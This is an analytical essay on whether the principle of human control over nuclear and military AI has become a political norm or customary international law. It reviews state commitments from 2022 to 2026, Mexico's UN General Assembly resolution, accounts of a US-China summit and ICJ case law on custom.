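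Researchers can get around this problem by studying contact that starts or stops for reasons unrelated to the dispute. Matt Malis (2021) used the State Department's practice of replacing ambassadors about every three years. Because the timing of departures depends largely on this schedule, the interruptions are close to an experiment. Malis found that turnover raised the risk of conflict and reduced American exports. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary diplomacy matters, but it concerns people who live in a country and deal with its government every day. A summit dialogue that meets for a few hours twice a year is a much weaker form of contact.

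Meetings that continue on schedule when relations are bad are also better evidence than meetings that leaders arrange when relations are good. The Soviet response to American complaints under the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1983 is useful for this reason, whereas the US-China AI dialogue has not yet been through a year of bad relations.

### Disputes that talks expose

Talks can also make a disagreement worse. Two governments may both support "human control" for years until someone asks them to define it. Each then has to defend a position in public, lawyers and legislators at home take notice, and a later concession looks like a defeat. In 2013, governments could agree that international law applied to cyberspace because they did not specify how. An attempt to specify this in 2017 ended in mutual accusations. On this view, diplomats should leave terms vague where that helps governments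 agree, until someone has to act on them.

Defenders of frank talks reply that the disagreement existed before anyone mentioned it, and that a government can prepare only for differences it knows about. The 2017 failure also supports their view, because the later expert group learned from it which fear had blocked agreement and wrote a sentence to address that fear. This is roughly what Wiener's theory would predict, since the dissenters could object before anyone asked them to comply.

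A private exchange on cyber attacks is a harder case. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the Volt Typhoon intrusions at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December. The Americans present understood the remarks as a warning about US support for Taiwan. In public, Beijing continued to deny any involvement. The talk did not narrow the dispute, and it may have alarmed Washington more than the usual denials did. But it gave American officials, who had been guessing at the purpose of the intrusions, a better idea of what Beijing wanted to deter.

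The case for vagueness seems strongest for political statements that nobody will have to apply soon, and it is weak for anything officials must use in a hurry. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the decision to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Governments can leave "elaborate" undefined until 2028, but a duty officer who has to report an escaped AI agent needs terms that are already clear.

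## How shared statements become norms and customary law

Seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons have declared publicly that people, not AI systems, should control those weapons. No treaty obliges them to do so, and they do not all mean the same thing by control. But rival governments have repeated this idea more often than any other about AI, which makes it the best case for seeing how shared statements might become a rule. A statement first becomes a political norm when governments begin to judge one another by it. They may later come to regard the norm as legally binding, though most norms never become law.

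### How a statement becomes a political norm

Most research on this stage starts from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. In their account, a norm emerges when "norm entrepreneurs" persuade others to see a problem as they do. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, for example, campaigned in the 1860s for the protection of wounded soldiers, and governments adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. If enough governments accept a new norm, it cascades, and the rest follow with much less persuasion because they want approval or fear standing out. In the final stage, internalisation, officials follow the norm without thinking about it.

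Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that a norm seldom begins to spread rapidly, or "cascade", before about a third of the world's states have accepted it. Around 60 governments, close to a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. But a norm may also need the support of particular states to achieve its purpose. Only nine states could let a machine launch a nuclear weapon, so support for a norm against this among the other 184 UN members is little evidence of whether one of the nine will do it.

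Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, argue that a norm spreads more easily when it suits the interests and values of the main states, when others can verify compliance, and when somebody can enforce it. Human control of nuclear launches does well only on the first condition, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. Sweijs and Romansky also warn of "norm signalling", in which a government adopts a norm for the sake of its reputation without changing its behaviour.

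How governments react to a breach is better evidence of a norm than how many of them support it. If governments take a norm seriously, they protest when another government breaks it, and the accused government usually denies the act or claims an exception. Until governments have reacted to a breach, outsiders can hardly tell whether they are following a norm or just a habit.

### The test for custom

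The statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explained in sixteen conclusions how to recognise it. The first of its two elements is practice, meaning what states do and say in their official capacity, and sometimes what they refrain from doing. Practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but there is no minimum duration. The second is *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or permits the practice. A lawyer has to establish each element separately, although the same document may be evidence of both.

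The Commission drew heavily on two ICJ judgments. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed along a line equally distant from each country's coast. West Germany, whose coast curves inwards, would have received a small share. A 1958 convention contained this rule, but West Germany had not ratified it, so its neighbours argued that the rule had become customary law.

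The Court disagreed. It required practice that was "both extensive and virtually uniform", including the practice of states whose interests the rule specially affected. The two countries could cite about fifteen boundaries. More than half of the states involved had joined the convention or were about to, so they were presumably just applying it. Nothing showed that the others had drawn such lines because they felt legally bound to. The judges pointed out that governments also follow rules of ceremony and protocol almost without exception, but out of courtesy or tradition.

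The 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States set a looser standard for state practice. Nicaragua had complained that the United States was mining its harbours and supporting rebels. The Court could not apply the UN Charter directly because of an American reservation, so it had to decide whether the ban on the use of force was also customary law. It found that the ban was customary law, even though states often break it. Practice need not be perfect as long as states treat departures from the rule as breaches, and a government that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule strengthens the rule.

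The judges in the Nicaragua case also accepted states' support for certain General Assembly resolutions as evidence that those states considered the rules in them legally binding. But agreement between two governments is not enough to establish customary law. Nicaragua and the United States largely agreed on what the rule was, and the Court held that state practice still had to confirm it.

Two refinements affect AI directly. First, states particularly involved in an activity count for more in judging whether practice is general. The International Law Commission added that this does not refer to a state's power, since otherwise the strongest countries could write the law. Second, a state that objects clearly and publicly while a rule is forming, and keeps objecting, is exempt from it as a "persistent objector". In 1951, for example, the International Court of Justice held that a ten-mile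 limit on the width of enclosed bays could not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it.

### What governments have promised since 2022

In January 2021 a US advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recommended that leading states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment in August 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this commitment and most of the later statements, and Lonergan quotes the Chinese readout of September 2026.

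| Date | Government | Wording | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | Nuclear weapons |
| August 2022 | US, Britain, France | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | The launch decision, the advice behind it and its execution |
| October 2022 | US | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | The same, for presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use |
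| September 2024 | Endorsers of the Seoul declaration | Nearly the same as August 2022 | The same |
| November 2024 | US, China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The launch decision |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons generally |
| February 2026 | India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Nuclear decisions |
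| May 2026 | US | A human "in the loop" in all cases | The same as October 2022 |
| 2026 | Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | China | "AI must be kept under human control" | All AI |

Pakistan has also said it supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea.

Whether a launch broke a promise could depend on these differences in scope. Suppose an AI system misreads satellite data and reports 200 incoming missiles. A president with only minutes to decide believes the report and orders a launch. Under Biden and Xi's wording, the launch breaks no promise, because a person made the decision. Under the August 2022 wording, a person should also have been checking the warning, because it was critical to informing the decision. Russia's phrase "decisive role" could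 be read either way.

The phrase "in the loop" is imprecise. The Pentagon used it in 2012 for a weapon that needs an operator to select and authorise each target, as opposed to one whose operator is "on the loop" and can only step in to stop it. A nuclear warning system does not select targets, so governments would have to decide what the phrase requires for such a system. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to carry out the principle.

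The spread of these statements fits the norm life cycle fairly well. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, asked China and Russia to match the three Western commitments, which he called "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. Six months later, China reached an agreement with the United States on narrower terms than the US government had accepted for itself. In the meantime China had declined the Seoul declaration, perhaps partly because its wording was broader.

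The commitment has also survived a change of US president. The Trump administration rejected several UN texts on AI that its predecessor might have accepted, yet it repeated the nuclear promise in October 2025 and May 2026. This is the best evidence that the norm has some force of its own. It is less clear that the norm has changed anyone's conduct, because the nuclear powers may all have intended to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons anyway. The norm may be valuable because it makes a later change of mind more conspicuous.

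### The General Assembly resolution

Mexico then tried to turn these separate promises into a general demand. Its draft resolution concerned AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems used to detect an attack, advise leaders and send orders to the forces. Consultations began in July 2025. When Mexico introduced the text that October, it assured delegates that the resolution proposed no new mechanism or process, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

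In the final text of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight be maintained over nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" and, as far as national security allows, to inform other states of how they carry out these policies. In the preamble, it takes note of the US-China statement of 2024 and the French and British commitment, and urges similar declarations.

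The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, as Klare reported. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution had the support of 69 per cent of the governments that voted or abstained, but no government with nuclear weapons voted for it.

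Most of the opponents and abstainers did not object to human control itself. France, Britain and the United States complained in a joint statement, published as France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), that the text gave too little weight to AI's potential benefits. They then repeated their own commitment almost word for word. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan said the draft ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how much nuclear states disclose about those systems.

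These reasons may be sincere, but the resolution also called for more disclosure than the three-power commitment. A government can repeat a sentence about human control without revealing how its command system works. The Assembly asked governments to publish their policies and give some account of how they implement them.

Supporters also had reservations. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Egypt regretted the loss of stronger language on disarmament during the consultations, and that the nuclear states "still elected to turn their back" on the result. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text did not address the particular problems of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. Japan valued Mexico's efforts but abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Zimbabwe (2025) explained that its vote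 did not license any use of nuclear weapons.

Zimbabwe's point matters for the legal question because many of the 118 governments want to abolish nuclear weapons, and they would be wary of a legal rule that seemed to accept a launch as long as a person ordered it. They support human control as a temporary precaution, which is why the phrase "pending the total elimination" of the weapons recurs in the resolution and in its supporters' statements.

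In its 1996 opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the ICJ considered a long series of General Assembly resolutions that condemned their use. The Court saw the resolutions as a clear sign of deep concern, but found that they did not show a general conviction that the law already prohibited such use, because many states had voted against them or abstained. Mexico's resolution has the same weakness, and none of the states it would affect most supported it.

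In November 2026, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said the country was still promoting an initiative to keep AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (95.5 WSB, 2026, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*).

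### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Accounts of the presidents' meeting in November 2026 differ on whether it extended the norm from nuclear weapons to all military force.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement in three ways in one interview, quoted by AsiaOne. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement in a drone's choice of target, while the third would let the drone choose alone if an officer had started the operation.

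In the Chinese account, from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence refers to AI in general, without mentioning the armed forces, and describes Xi's request rather than an agreement between the two men. The same account says Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it includes no statement from him about human control.

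The two accounts are compatible. Readouts are short and selective, and Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. But the accounts share only the idea that people should control AI, which is too general to apply to a case. If an American commander sent a swarm of armed boats to clear a strait, and the swarm chose and sank twelve vessels without human approval, the United States would have kept its word under one of Bessent's sentences and broken it under another. Chinese officials could not cite their own published account to show that the United States had accepted any military rule.

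It is too early to say that the two powers share a rule on military AI. In public, they share a slogan from which each could derive a different rule. This also blocks the next step in the norm life cycle, because neither government can credibly accuse the other of breaching a standard that the two have described differently.

Other American conduct also raises doubts about the broad version. About eleven weeks before Bessent's interview, US and Russian diplomats removed the requirement for human review of AI-selected targets from the UN text on autonomous weapons, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). If Washington had believed that people must be involved in any military decision, it would have had little reason to oppose that requirement. Its opposition is easier to reconcile with a promise limited to major operations.

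A public statement by one government can sometimes bind it without a treaty or custom. In the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974, the ICJ held France to announcements by its president and ministers that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The Court looked for an intention to be bound. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers are presumed able to make such commitments, but a treasury secretary who describes a military understanding on television is unlikely to create a legal obligation.

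### Practice, conviction or neither

Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, both official statements and physical acts count as state practice. This makes the record of practice on human control look more substantial than it is, because almost all of it consists of statements.

| Item | Evidence of practice | Evidence of legal conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Three-power commitment, 2022 | Statements by three nuclear states | None; they call it a policy and a commitment |
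| US defence legislation for 2025 | An act of Congress that requires "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | None; it states national policy |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | A joint position of two nuclear states | None; they affirmed a "need", not a duty |
| Assembly resolution, 2025 | Votes by 118 states without nuclear weapons | Weak, given the votes against and abstentions |
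| Indian, Russian and US statements, 2026 | Further statements by nuclear states | None |
| Chinese readout, September 2026 | A one-sided statement on all AI | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Two differing accounts | None |

Nuclear command systems are among governments' best-kept secrets, so nobody outside a few command posts can see whether governments do what they have promised. This secrecy also keeps their conduct from helping to form customary law because, as the International Law Commission explained in its commentary, conduct counts only once other states know about it.

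The Soviet system Perimeter is a good example. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if the country's leaders were dead. The version that entered service in the mid-1980s left the final decision to officers in a deep bunker. The Soviet Union, a state whose conduct would weigh heavily in forming customary law, was therefore keeping human control in practice. But outsiders learned of this only after the Cold War, and Soviet officials seem to have acted out of fear of a mistaken launch, not a sense of legal duty.

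The fact that no machine has ever launched a nuclear weapon in war is also little evidence of a customary rule against it. No person has launched one in war since 1945 either, so states have had no occasion to follow such a rule or break it. The Permanent Court of International Justice faced a similar argument in 1927 in the Lotus case, which followed a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. France argued that states generally did not prosecute foreign sailors for such accidents. The court replied that abstaining could show a custom only if states had abstained because they felt obliged to.

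A consensus report on autonomous weapons contains better evidence that states believe they are legally bound than any of the nuclear statements do. In September 2026 the UN expert group, which includes the United States, Russia and China, agreed that the law requires control and human judgement in the use of such weapons. Turkey's reservation, that "must" referred only to existing duties, could even strengthen this evidence, since it implies that some duty of this kind is already law. But the report does not specify how much judgement is required, and the duties Turkey had in mind probably come from treaties on the conduct of war.

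Human control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons is therefore a political norm, and a fairly strong one among the states that matter most. It is not yet customary law, because the practice is mostly verbal or hidden and no nuclear-armed state has publicly said that international law forbids it to hand the decision to a machine. The wider claim that people must take part in every military decision involving AI is not yet an established political norm between the United States and China.

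### A norm offered by one power

The United States has also tried to set standards for military AI without first agreeing on them with its rivals. In February 2023, at the military AI summit in The Hague, it published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other governments to endorse it. The declaration is not legally binding. Governments that endorse it should have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the operators of AI systems, test the systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

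The February version included the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, in nearly the same words as in 2022, but the promise was gone by the time the United States announced the first group of endorsers that November. This may be because most of the governments Washington hoped to attract had no nuclear weapons. As a result, the text with the most supporters left out the best-known part of the American position.

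More than 50 governments had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. Most were American allies or partners, and neither China nor Russia was among them. Critics cited by Sweijs and Romansky object that it does not define "responsible" AI, but it is still far more detailed than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on. A government can include more detail in a text it writes for its friends than in one it negotiates with a rival, where a single clause may be all that both sides can accept.

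Both approaches fall short as steps towards custom. The declaration describes conduct precisely enough for others to tell whether a government follows it, but its supporters are not representative of the leading military powers. The Biden-Xi statement has the right participants but very little content. The declaration is also vulnerable to domestic politics in the United States, its sponsor. The United States voted against the General Assembly's main resolution on military AI in 2025 because it feared a global governance regime, and a sponsor that distrusts international rules will find it hard to recruit new supporters.

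The declaration encourages legal reviews of military AI, and this part does rest on existing law. More than 170 states already have a treaty duty to review new weapons under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. If governments explained how they examine AI systems in these reviews, and said they considered the reviews legally required, they would provide the combination of practice and legal conviction that the human control statements lack.

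### Do voluntary texts help custom to form?

Supporters of non-binding talks can point to the Nicaragua judgment. The ICJ cited the Helsinki Final Act, which its signatories had deliberately kept from being a treaty, as part of its evidence that states considered the ban on force to be law. RSIS similarly argues that Mexico's resolution, though it binds nobody, gives later talks a reference point and creates some expectations of responsible conduct.

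Outer space is an even closer precedent. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union each declared that they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in orbit. That October, the General Assembly passed a resolution without opposition that welcomed these statements and called on all states not to station such weapons there. The two powers and many others accepted the ban as law in the Outer Space Treaty four years later, a shorter period than has passed since the nuclear commitment of 2022.

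The contrary view is that governments call a text voluntary to keep it from becoming customary law. The 2015 cyber norms were labelled voluntary, and few governments have since described them as law. Each time states say they follow a standard by choice, they add to the evidence that they lack the legal conviction that custom requires. A voluntary promise may also weaken the demand for a binding one. The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons left open whether future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

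In the statement that explained their votes in 2025, France and its two allies denied that the treaty banning nuclear weapons "in any way contributes to" customary law. Governments repeat such denials so that no court later holds them to a rule they never accepted. The three made no similar denial about human control. They rejected the resolution's text but endorsed the principle, so they would struggle to claim later that they had persistently objected to the principle. Russia could make that claim more easily. It has opposed using "meaningful human control" and similar terms in international agreements because, in its view, international law does not clearly define them.

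On balance, non-binding talks seem to help, mainly by settling what a rule would contain. The Helsinki text could serve as evidence of law because the UN Charter already banned the use of force. In 1963, the two main powers supported the resolution that quoted their statements. Mexico's resolution also took note of a joint statement by two rivals, but one of them voted against it and the other abstained. Calling a commitment voluntary does less damage to its chances of becoming law than such votes do, since a government can later drop the label without changing its position on the substance.

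### Conduct that would change the verdict

The simplest change would be for states to use legal language. If a foreign ministry's legal adviser stated that international law requires a human decision before any nuclear launch, the statement would be evidence that the state considers the rule legally binding. If the United States, China and Russia all voted for a resolution that said so, that would be much stronger evidence.

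Governments could also make some of their practice public without exposing secrets. They might publish the rule that a launch order is invalid unless a named class of officer has authenticated it, or explain how people check a computer's warning before it reaches the leader. The Assembly asked for something like this in 2025. Rivals could not confirm everything, but a government can be embarrassed if it later departs from a procedure it has published.

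The United States and China might create a custom that binds only the two of them. In the Right of Passage case of 1960, the ICJ found that long practice between Portugal and India had given Portuguese civilians and goods a right to cross Indian territory to reach Portuguese enclaves. It found no such right for troops, despite repeated crossings, because Portugal had needed India's permission each time. Similarly, American and Chinese leaders could affirm human control at every summit for twenty years without creating a binding custom, if each continued to treat human control as a choice.

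A suspected breach would best show whether states treat human control over nuclear launches as law. Suppose leaked intelligence showed that a nuclear power had connected an AI system directly to its launch controls. If other governments protested that this was illegal, and the accused replied that an officer could still stop the launch, both sides would be treating human control as law and arguing about what it requires. If the accused instead replied that its command system was nobody else's business, and the others let the matter drop, their silence would be evidence against such a law.
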